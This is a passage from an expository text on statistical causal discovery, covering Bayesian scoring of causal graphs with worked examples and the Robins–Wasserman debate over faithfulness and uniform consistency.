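| X yes | 4 | 1 |
| X no | 1 | 4 |

Setting every $\alpha_{ijk}$ to 1 makes all values of each conditional probability equally likely before any data are seen. The formula then amounts to predicting the cases one at a time. After $m$ yeses in $t$ cases, the probability of another yes is $(m+1)/(t+2)$.

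Without an arrow from $X$ to $Y$, the five yeses and five noes of $Y$ have probability $5!\,5!/11! = 1/2772$. With an arrow, you predict $Y$ separately for each value of $X$. When $X$ is yes, four yeses and a no have probability $\frac12 \cdot \frac23 \cdot \frac34 \cdot \frac45 \cdot \frac16 = \frac1{30}$, and the order makes no difference. The cases where $X$ is no also have probability $1/30$, so $Y$ contributes a factor of $1/900$. $X$ contributes the same factor to both graphs, so the data are $2772/900$, or about 3, times as probable with the arrow as without it.

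An extra arrow splits the cases into smaller groups, and the predictions in each group start without any information from the other groups. This lowers the graph's score, but here the arrow improves the predictions by slightly more than enough to compensate. With 100 observations in the same proportions, the odds in favor of the arrow would be about 37 million to one.

The arrow from $Y$ to $X$ gets exactly the same score as the arrow from $X$ to $Y$, with ten observations or with 100, so the data provide a lot of evidence about whether $X$ and $Y$ are linked but none about the direction of the link.

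### Priors that give equivalent graphs equal scores

The two directions are Markov equivalent, so they should score the same on any data. With uniform priors they tied only because the table is symmetric. If five observations instead fall 3, 1, 0, 1 in the same four cells, the formula gives $1/1200$ for $X \to Y$ and $1/1440$ for $Y \to X$, a preference that comes entirely from the priors.

The imaginary cases explain what went wrong. In the graph $X \to Y$, the prior for $Y$ contains two imaginary cases for each value of $X$, four in all, but the prior for $X$ contains only two. No single imaginary sample could have produced both. The priors that Heckerman, Geiger and Chickering proposed in 1995 fix this by taking every count from one imaginary sample of size $\alpha$:

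$$\alpha_{ijk} = \alpha\,P(\text{variable } i \text{ has value } k \text{ and its causes have combination } j),$$

where $P$ is your prior guess at the joint distribution. With $\alpha = 4$ and a uniform guess, both directions score $1/1120$ on the five observations. Heckerman reports a proof that, for graphs with an arrow between every pair of variables, priors of this form are the only ones that keep the parameters independent and make equivalent graphs tie. Other graphs can borrow their priors from these, provided that a variable's prior depends only on its own direct causes.

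You still have to choose $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 4$, the odds for an arrow in the ten-observation table fall from 3.1 to 2.2.

### Priors on graphs, and averaging over them

The prior on graphs can favour one causal direction even when the data don't distinguish between them. If $X$ happened before $Y$, you can give $Y \to X$ a prior probability of zero. Heckerman's tutorial describes several less drastic priors. One puts the variables in a time order and assigns a probability to each possible arrow separately, which takes $n(n-1)/2$ judgements. Another starts from the graph you expect and penalises others by how far they depart from it. The most common choice is to treat all graphs as equally likely, mostly for convenience.

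The probability of a link depends on how equal priors are assigned. In the ten-observation example, equal priors on the three possible graphs give a probability of 86%, or 43% for each direction. Equal priors on "link" and "no link" give 75%. The first figure is higher because counting the two directions separately gives a link twice the prior weight of no link.

Once the graphs have probabilities, you can average over them instead of choosing one. If somebody sets $X$ to yes, the probability that $Y$ is yes becomes $5/7$ under $X \to Y$ and stays at $1/2$ under the other two graphs. Weighting by the probabilities of the three graphs gives 59%. If somebody merely observes that $X$ is yes, $X$ is evidence about $Y$ whichever way the arrow runs, and the weighted average is 68%. The two figures differ because the arrow may run from $Y$ to $X$.

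### Approximations and search

A common shortcut for large samples is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

$$\log P(D \mid G) \approx \log P(D \mid \hat\theta, G) - \frac{d}{2}\log N.$$

The first term measures how well the graph fits the data with its best parameters $\hat\theta$. The second is a penalty that grows with the number of parameters $d$ and the number of cases $N$. BIC needs no prior on the parameters. In the ten-observation example, the arrow improves the fit by 1.93 and adds one parameter, which carries a penalty of $\frac12 \log 10 = 1.15$. The difference of 0.78 corresponds to odds of 2.2 to 1.

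Even with a fast score, there can be too many graphs to score them all. Chickering and colleagues proved that finding the best one is NP-hard once variables may have more than one direct cause, so researchers use shortcuts that may miss it. Greedy search starts from some graph, tries adding, removing or reversing each arrow one at a time, makes the change that raises the score most, and stops when no change raises it. Each step is fast because the score is a product with one factor per variable, and adding an arrow into $Y$ changes only $Y$'s factor.

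Greedy search can stop at a graph that scores higher than all its neighbours but isn't the best overall. The usual remedy is to change the graph at random and search again from there. Chickering found that, for the same computing time, random restarts produced better graphs than a more systematic search.

On 10,000 records simulated from the ALARM network, a search by Spirtes and Meek first added arrows until the score stopped improving, then deleted arrows until it stopped improving again. Heckerman reports that the resulting graph differed from the true one by one missing arrow. TETRAD II had made more mistakes on such data.

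### College plans

Heckerman's main example with real data uses the same Wisconsin survey of 10,318 high school seniors that Spirtes and colleagues analyzed with PC and FCI. The sociologists William Sewell and Vimal Shah recorded each student's sex, socioeconomic status (four levels), IQ (four levels), parental encouragement (low or high) and whether they planned to go to college. Heckerman ruled out graphs in which anything caused sex or socioeconomic status, or in which college plans caused anything, and scored all the rest.

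In the best graph, sex and status affect parental encouragement, status and encouragement affect IQ, and status, encouragement and IQ all affect college plans. Sex therefore affects plans only through parental encouragement. The second-best graph reverses one arrow, so that IQ affects encouragement. In the 1996 version of the tutorial, the two graphs have log scores of −45,653 and −45,699, and the best graph has a posterior probability of almost exactly one. Varying the imaginary sample size from 3 to 40 made no qualitative difference to the results.

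That certainty is worth checking, because Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines had chosen the second graph by independence tests. The two graphs aren't equivalent. The best one implies that sex and IQ are independent given status and encouragement. In the second, encouragement is a collider between sex and IQ, so they are independent given status alone. The tutorial prints all the counts, so readers can test both implications. The second graph's independence fits the counts well (chi-squared about 15 on 12 degrees of freedom, p about 0.24), while the best graph's fits worse (about 40 on 24, p about 0.02).

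The best graph scores higher than the second because it is simpler, needing 32 parameters for encouragement and IQ rather than 44. With this sample, BIC adds about 55 points of log score for the 12 fewer parameters and subtracts only about 12 for the worse fit. Spirtes (2010), in *Introduction to Causal Inference*, describes the penalty in such scores as a simplicity assumption, which plays the role that faithfulness plays for independence tests. Here the two assumptions lead to opposite arrows. A difference in parameter count seems too weak a reason to be nearly certain that parents' encouragement raises IQ, rather than that parents encourage brighter children.

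Heckerman was suspicious of a different arrow, the one from status to IQ. He tried replacing it with an unmeasured variable $H$ that affects both, giving $H$ between two and six possible values. The best such graph was $2 \times 10^{10}$ times as probable as the best graph without $H$. Heckerman took this as strong evidence for a latent common cause, possibly something like "parent quality", provided that he hadn't left out a reasonable graph.

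The 2022 revision of the tutorial adds a graph that the original left out, in which status affects $H$ and $H$ affects IQ. This graph scores the same as the one in which $H$ affects both, because a chain and a fork are equivalent. If the two graphs are equally likely beforehand, the probability that $H$ causes status is only one half.

In the printed version $H$ has two values, and the best graph without it can produce every distribution that the graph with $H$ can. So the huge factor also doesn't mean that $H$ explains something the simpler graphs can't. The graph with $H$ just needs fewer parameters, 19 for status, $H$ and IQ, compared with 27 for status and IQ in the other graph. One reason suggested in the revision is that the formula treats "low", "lower middle", "upper middle" and "high" as unordered labels, and $H$ helps to capture their order.

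### Scoring compared with independence tests

Heckerman, Meek and Cooper argue that scoring has three advantages over independence testing: it doesn't depend on categorical decisions that a finite sample can get wrong, it can make finer distinctions between graphs, and it can combine several graphs in one conclusion.

The ten-observation table illustrates the first of these. Pearson's chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.058, so at the 0.05 level PC would delete the edge. The closely related likelihood-ratio test gives 0.0496, so PC would keep it. Odds of 2 or 3 to 1 describe such weak evidence much better. The advantage disappears if you then keep only the top graph, as most users of these scores do. The college plans example also shows that a graph's probability can be close to one just because a better graph was left off the list.

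Both approaches assume the causal Markov condition. Heckerman doesn't assume faithfulness separately, because it follows from the priors. If the prior spreads smoothly over all parameter values, the values at which two effects cancel exactly have probability zero, but near-cancellations have positive probability. With Bayesian tests, as with ordinary ones, no sample size is guaranteed to keep the chance of error small whatever the truth is.

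The main difficulty is computation, especially with latent variables. Drużdżel lists hidden variables among the strengths of Bayesian learning "in principle", but describes the approach as "essentially intractable". The formula needs only counts when the data are complete, but with an unobserved two-valued $H$, an exact calculation would have to sum over $2^{10318}$ ways of filling in the Wisconsin records. Heckerman instead used an approximation, running the fitting procedure from 100 random starting points for each graph. He also had to decide where $H$ might go. FCI doesn't require a list of possible latent variables, though its conclusions are less specific.

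### Later methods

The search Spirtes and Meek tried on ALARM moved between equivalence classes instead of individual graphs. Meek and Chickering developed this idea into Greedy Equivalence Search (GES). Chickering proved in 2002 that GES finds the right class in the large-sample limit if there are no latent common causes and the distribution is faithful, even though it makes only the best single change at each step. Later versions run in parallel on many more variables.

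Other researchers combined scoring with independence tests. One hybrid, GFCI, starts with a fast version of GES, then applies FCI's reasoning to allow for latent common causes. Another uses Bayesian scores to estimate how reliable each independence judgment is and applies the most reliable first, so that a less reliable judgment can't override a more reliable one.

Mani, Spirtes and Cooper (2012) also use scoring, but they search for the pattern A → C, B → C, C → D, as in Scheines's four-variable example, rather than a whole graph. Their search finds such patterns reliably in large samples of discrete data, even when latent common causes exist.

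In 2018 Xun Zheng and colleagues replaced step-by-step search with continuous optimisation. They put the strengths of all the linear effects among $n$ variables into a matrix $W$ and required that $\operatorname{tr}(e^{W \circ W}) = n$, where $W \circ W$ is $W$ with every entry squared. The equation holds exactly when the graph has no cycles, so a standard optimiser can adjust all the arrows at once. In 2021 Alexander Reisach and colleagues showed that much of the method's success on simulated data came from an artefact of the simulations, in which variables later in the causal order tended to have larger variances. Performance dropped sharply when they rescaled the variables to equal variance.

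Scoring can't break the tie between equivalent graphs without further assumptions about the distributions. Spirtes gives the example of A → B ← C ← D and A → B ← C → D. When the effects are linear, these graphs tie if all the variables are normally distributed, but not if at most one error term is normal. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023) applies scoring to just two variables, using models flexible enough to fit a wide range of distributions. Most earlier methods did well on data that suited their assumptions, while this paper's method did well on all the benchmarks. Its weaker assumptions don't guarantee that the causal direction is identifiable, so it accepts some chance of error.

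In applied work, uncertainty about which graph is right can be the main result. *Bayesian causal discovery for policy decision making* uses scoring to study what affects school attendance and other educational outcomes in Australia. It argues that policy problems are complex enough to leave "many near equally probable causal pathways", so reporting a single best graph would give policymakers false confidence.

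## Judging whether data alone can support a causal conclusion

Bayesian scoring requires a prior probability for every graph. The volume's four-part exchange on search is largely about the prior probability that two variables have no latent common cause. Robins and Wasserman opened the exchange with an argument they had already made in a technical report.

### The argument from unmeasured common causes

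Robins and Wasserman, in *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association Without Background Knowledge*, accept the theorem that if the distribution is faithful to the causal graph, there are search methods whose chance of error goes to zero as the sample grows. They object that this limit holds fixed the probability that $X$ and $Y$ have no latent common cause, so a large enough sample outweighs that probability, however small it is. Because real samples are finite, the probability has to be judged relative to the sample size. Robins and Wasserman prove that if it is small in this sense, the data alone can't identify causal relationships, even under faithfulness.

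A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose $X$ comes before $Y$ and the two have a correlation of zero in a sample of $n$ cases. Consider three explanations:

- no common cause and no effect of $X$ on $Y$
- a common cause but no effect
- a common cause and an effect that it hides

The first explanation implies a population correlation of exactly zero. If the other two are equally likely beforehand, and every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely under each, then the data from $n$ cases are about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ times as probable under the first explanation as under either of the others. With 10,000 cases, that factor is about 80.

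| Prior probability of no common cause | Cases | Probability that $X$ affects $Y$, before the data | After the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10,000 | 25% | 0.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 46% |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 | 50% | 28% |
| 1/1,000 | 100,000,000 | 50% | 6% |

Someone who starts in the second row learns almost nothing from 10,000 cases.

Robins and Wasserman next assume that working epidemiologists, econometricians and social scientists do start there. Experience has taught these researchers to expect confounding. There are also so many potential common causes that at least one of them very likely affects both $X$ and $Y$. Robins and Wasserman conclude that observational studies can never reliably establish or rule out small effects, and that even a fairly large association doesn't justify a causal conclusion without knowledge of the subject.

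I find the premise plausible, but it supports the conclusion about small effects much better than it would support a similar one about large effects, because most of the many common causes may be weak. The table assumes that confounding can be of any size. If it is usually weak, though, it can't hide a large effect, so a correlation near zero is good evidence that any effect is small.

Glymour, Spirtes and Richardson defended the possibility of such inferences in their reply, and a rejoinder and a response followed. Two people from each side then co-wrote *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003), which first appeared as a technical report in 2000. Its short section on Bayesian inference summarises Robins and Wasserman's result and cites the reply for a discussion of it, but doesn't go through the rejoinder or the response.

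According to that section, search works if you give each graph a fixed positive probability and spread the prior smoothly over its parameters, because the troublesome cases then matter less as the sample grows. If the probability of no confounding is small relative to the sample size, the Bayesian test never reaches a decision. The four authors let the prior vary with the sample size only as a mathematical way to represent a small prior. They write that the question of which priors are more reasonable "depends on subject matter knowledge". This concedes a good deal to Robins and Wasserman, since you then need such knowledge to decide whether to trust the search.

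### A large effect that the data hide

The joint paper also makes the argument without priors. In its main example, $X$ is the number of cigarettes someone smokes in a year, $Y$ is a later measure of disease, and $Z$ stands for all their common causes, which nobody has measured. All three have a variance of 1, and

$$X = aZ + e_X, \qquad Y = bX + cZ + e_Y,$$

so the correlation between $X$ and $Y$ is $b + ac$. Take $b = 0.72$, $a = 0.9$ and $c = -0.8$. Smoking has a large effect on disease, but the confounding contributes $0.9 \times -0.8 = -0.72$ and the correlation is exactly zero. Faithfulness rules this case out.

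If $c$ is −0.79 instead, the distribution is faithful, so the theorem about search applies, but the correlation is only $0.72 - 0.711 = 0.009$. You would need about 97,000 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 0.05 level. With 1,000 cases the chance is about 6%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. If $c$ is −0.799, you would need about 9.7 million cases for the same 80% chance.

Until the test detects the correlation, the search returns the conclusion that smoking doesn't cause the disease. After that it returns "no conclusion", because a correlation between $X$ and $Y$ is compatible with graphs with and without an arrow from $X$ to $Y$. So even 9.7 million cases would only change the output from a wrong answer to "no conclusion".

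Near-cancellation isn't so rare, even if exact cancellation has probability zero. If you draw $a$, $b$ and $c$ at random from all their possible values, about 8% of draws give a correlation below 0.062, roughly the smallest significant correlation in a sample of 1,000. In about half of those draws, the effect of $X$ on $Y$ is larger than 0.2.

### Two kinds of consistency

The example separates two guarantees. A method is pointwise consistent if, for each fixed true state of the world $P$, its chance of error goes to zero as the sample grows:

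$$\lim_{n \to \infty} P(\text{error}) = 0 \quad \text{for every allowed } P.$$

It is uniformly consistent if the worst case also goes to zero:

$$\lim_{n \to \infty}\, \sup_{P}\, P(\text{error}) = 0.$$

Under uniform consistency, missing an effect counts as an error only if the effect is larger than some threshold, which can be as small as you like. You can then name one sample size that keeps the chance of error small whichever allowed state is true. If a method is only pointwise consistent, the sample size you need depends on which state is true, and that is what you are trying to find out.

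Robins and colleagues prove that causal search from observational data can have the first guarantee but not the second. For any sample size, there is a faithful distribution with a large effect and a correlation too small to notice. Their results for the main cases are:

| Situation | Pointwise consistent test? | Uniformly consistent test? |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenters assign $X$ at random | Yes | Yes |
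| Time order known, all common causes measured, each with few values | Yes | Yes |
| Time order known, latent common causes possible | Yes, given faithfulness | No |
| Time order unknown, no latent common causes | Yes, given faithfulness | No |

Measuring more variables doesn't help while latent common causes remain possible. For linear systems with normal errors, the paper proves that no set of extra variables makes a uniformly consistent test possible. It also proves that no valid confidence interval for the effect eventually excludes the wrong values. These results hold for any kind of test, so they apply to Bayesian scores and BIC as well as to PC and FCI.

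This settled the mathematics. Thomas Richardson, who co-wrote the reply to Robins and Wasserman, states the result without objection in a survey of Robins's work, *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014).

### What to conclude from the theorem

The joint paper lists three ways to continue with observational studies, all of which it calls controversial: measure as many confounders as possible, calculate how the answer would change with different amounts of unmeasured confounding, or keep searching with methods that have weaker guarantees.

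Wasserman rejects the third. In a section of his undated course notes headed "Causal Discovery Is Impossible", he repeats the argument about uniform consistency. He adds that causal discovery is impossible because causal quantities are functions of unobserved variables, and nobody can estimate such functions. The notes cite a paper from 2015. His second argument would also rule out estimating effects from randomised trials, where the average effect of a treatment also depends on how unmeasured variables influence the outcome. Yet he says in the same notes that trials estimate this effect consistently. Causal inference depends instead on whether two different causal explanations could produce the same data. Randomisation excludes the rival explanations by design, whereas faithfulness is an assumption that excludes only some of them.

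The notes also give a three-variable example. $X$ comes before $Y$, which comes before $Z$. $X$ and $Y$ are dependent, as are $Y$ and $Z$, and $X$ is independent of $Z$ given $Y$. Given faithfulness, this pattern implies that nothing unmeasured affects both $Y$ and $Z$. Wasserman says the logic of search implies that "there are no confounding variables in the Universe", which is an overstatement, because a latent common cause of $X$ and $Y$ would produce the same pattern. I share some of Wasserman's surprise that anyone could learn about unmeasured variables from three columns of data.

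In 1996 the statistician David Freedman and the philosopher Paul Humphreys attacked the 1993 book on broader grounds, calling its approach fatally flawed. Kevin Korb and Chris Wallace replied in 1997, as did Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, who wrote the book. Humphreys and Freedman answered in 1999 that neither reply had changed their view. They held that the theorems imply nothing about samples of realistic size and that the book's examples show the algorithms failing. The result on uniform consistency supports the first criticism, at least where nobody can rule out near-cancellation. The second is too sweeping, since PC's result for the marsh grass agreed with the greenhouse experiment over the range of acidity in the data.

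Spirtes (2010) gives a practical reason to keep searching data for causal structure. Statistics books from 30 years earlier often used examples with fewer than ten variables, in fields where researchers plausibly had some background knowledge. Newer fields can have far more variables and much less background knowledge. This is a good reason to want search to work and to use it to choose which experiments to run, but it doesn't make the results more reliable.

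Another defence of faithfulness is that researchers already rely on it in ordinary practice. They often drop a variable from a regression because its coefficient is close to zero, and conclude that it has no effect. Robins and colleagues point out that this conclusion assumes faithfulness. Anyone who distrusts PC because it assumes faithfulness should therefore also distrust many published regressions.

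### Assumptions strong enough for a uniform guarantee

One response to near-cancellation is to assume that it doesn't happen. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2003) gives two ways to make this assumption for linear systems with normal errors.

The simpler assumption is λ-strong-faithfulness, where λ is a small positive number you choose. Whenever the graph doesn't imply that two variables are independent given some set of others, you assume that their correlation with that set held fixed is larger than λ in absolute value. Standard algorithms are then uniformly consistent without any changes, including FCI when there are latent common causes. With λ = 0.01, the assumption rules out the smoking example with $c = -0.79$. With λ = 0.005, it allows the example, but you can now calculate how large a sample any single test needs in the worst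 case, which is about 314,000 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.005.

This assumption also rules out weak arrows, since a very weak effect produces a very small correlation. Zhang and Spirtes's second assumption, the k-constraint, allows weak arrows. It requires each such correlation between two variables to be at least $k$ times the direct effect of one on the other, so a small correlation implies a small effect. But under this assumption the algorithms must return "no conclusion" more often, and in general they require every common cause to be measured.

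*A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2014) cites a 2013 analysis by Caroline Uhler and colleagues, which indicates that strong faithfulness is likely to be false, especially with many variables. The assumption requires every correlation between two variables, with any set of the others held fixed, to be either zero because of the graph or larger than λ. With ten variables there are 45 pairs, and 256 sets of other variables to hold fixed for each pair, which makes 11,520 correlations. With 20 variables there are about 50 million. Letting λ shrink as the sample grows reduces the problem somewhat.

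Spirtes and Zhang therefore propose a weaker assumption, k-triangle-faithfulness, which applies only where three variables $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are all directly connected to each other. If $Y$ is not a collider between $X$ and $Z$, the correlation between $X$ and $Z$ must be at least $k$ times the direct effect between them, whatever variables other than $Y$ you hold fixed. If $Y$ is a collider, the same must be true whenever the variables you hold fixed include $Y$.

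Spirtes and Zhang's weaker assumptions are enough for uniformly consistent estimates of some of the effects, though their method may miss arrows whose effects are small. It takes more computation than PC and uses less powerful tests. It also assumes there are no latent common causes, so it doesn't answer Robins and Wasserman's main objection. Spirtes and Zhang say it isn't clear whether their assumptions are substantially more likely to be true, or whether all of their modified procedures are more accurate in practice.

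A search can also check part of the faithfulness assumption. Suppose $X$ and $Z$ are each connected to $Y$ but not to each other. If $Y$ is a collider, no set that separates $X$ from $Z$ should contain $Y$, and if it isn't, every such set should. PC uses only the first separating set it finds. A cautious version of PC from 2006 checks more of them and marks the triple as ambiguous if some contain $Y$ and others don't. This doesn't help in the smoking example, because the check needs three measured variables and there are only two.

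In *On Learning Causal Structures from Non-Experimental Data without Any Faithfulness Assumption*, Lin and Zhang (2018) defend the usual methods without assuming that the true causal network is faithful. No algorithm can converge to the truth for every possible network, but they argue that a good algorithm should at least succeed on the faithful ones. This is a reason to prefer some algorithms over others, but it is not a basis for deciding when to believe their output.

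### Starting from an assumed graph

In Robins's own method, people who know the subject choose the graph and decide which confounders to measure, and the statistician then estimates the size of an effect. His interest in causation came from testifying in workers' compensation cases, where people asked him whether a chemical had "more probably than not" caused an illness. Such questions concern one suspected cause, and the people asking usually know a lot about the workplace.

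His chapter in the volume's last part is about direct effects, meaning effects of one treatment that don't go through another. Suppose doctors treat HIV patients twice and measure their immune cell counts in between. The first treatment has a direct effect if it changes survival when the second is held fixed. A made-up example shows that the obvious comparisons can mislead.

In this example, neither treatment affects survival. Half the patients have strong immune systems, which nobody records, and 90% of them survive, compared with 50% of the rest. A coin toss determines who gets the first treatment. The cell count is high in patients who get this treatment or have strong immune systems, and low in everyone else. Doctors then give the second treatment to 20% of patients with high counts and 80% of patients with low counts.

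| Comparison among patients who got the second treatment | Survival with the first treatment | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 70% | 58% |
| Only those with high cell counts | 70% | 90% |
| Robins's formula | 70% | 70% |

The first treatment looks helpful in the first row and harmful in the second. In the first row, the patients who got only the second treatment mostly have weak immune systems. In the second row, they all have strong ones, because the cell count is a collider between the first treatment and the immune system.

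Robins's formula averages survival over the cell counts that each first treatment would produce:

$$\sum_l P(\text{survive} \mid a_1, l, a_2)\,P(l \mid a_1),$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two treatments and $l$ is the cell count. Without the first treatment, half the patients have high counts and half low, which gives $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 70\%$. This is the product formula for interventions again, with the factors for the two treatments deleted. Robins published it in 1986, three years before the statement that Scheines describes as the first coherent one.

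The answer is right only if the assumed graph is right. Here the second treatment depends on the cell count and chance, and on nothing else that affects survival. If doctors had also considered how frail patients looked when choosing the treatment, the formula would be wrong. As Richardson and Rotnitzky say, nobody can be certain that epidemiologists have measured enough confounders. Even if they have, Robins and colleagues point out that uniformly consistent tests don't exist when the confounders take many values, unless you also assume something like smoothness. So the critics' method also depends on assumptions that you can't check with the data. But people who know the subject can at least argue about whether doctors take frailty into account, which is much easier than arguing about whether some unknown set of effects nearly cancels.

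Subject knowledge can also limit how large the confounding could be. In the smoking example, $a = 0.9$ means the common causes account for 81% of the variation in how much people smoke. If you have good reason to think that confounding contributes at most 0.1 to the correlation in either direction, an observed correlation of 0.009 puts the effect between about −0.09 and 0.11, apart from sampling error. That rules out an effect of 0.72 but leaves small effects undecided, as Robins and Wasserman said.

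Robins's chapter also turned out to be useful for search. If the first treatment has no direct effect, the recorded data needn't contain any independence that reveals this. But an independence appears if you weight each patient by one over the probability of their actual second treatment status, given their first treatment and cell count. In the example, patients who got only the second treatment have a weight of 5 if their immune systems are strong and 1.25 if they are weak. The two groups then count equally, and survival is 70% with or without the first treatment. Richardson, Robins and others have built a theory of graphs on such weighted independencies. Richardson and Rotnitzky expect it to lead to search algorithms that can find out much more than FCI about systems with latent variables, though they add in a footnote that these algorithms still won't be uniformly consistent.
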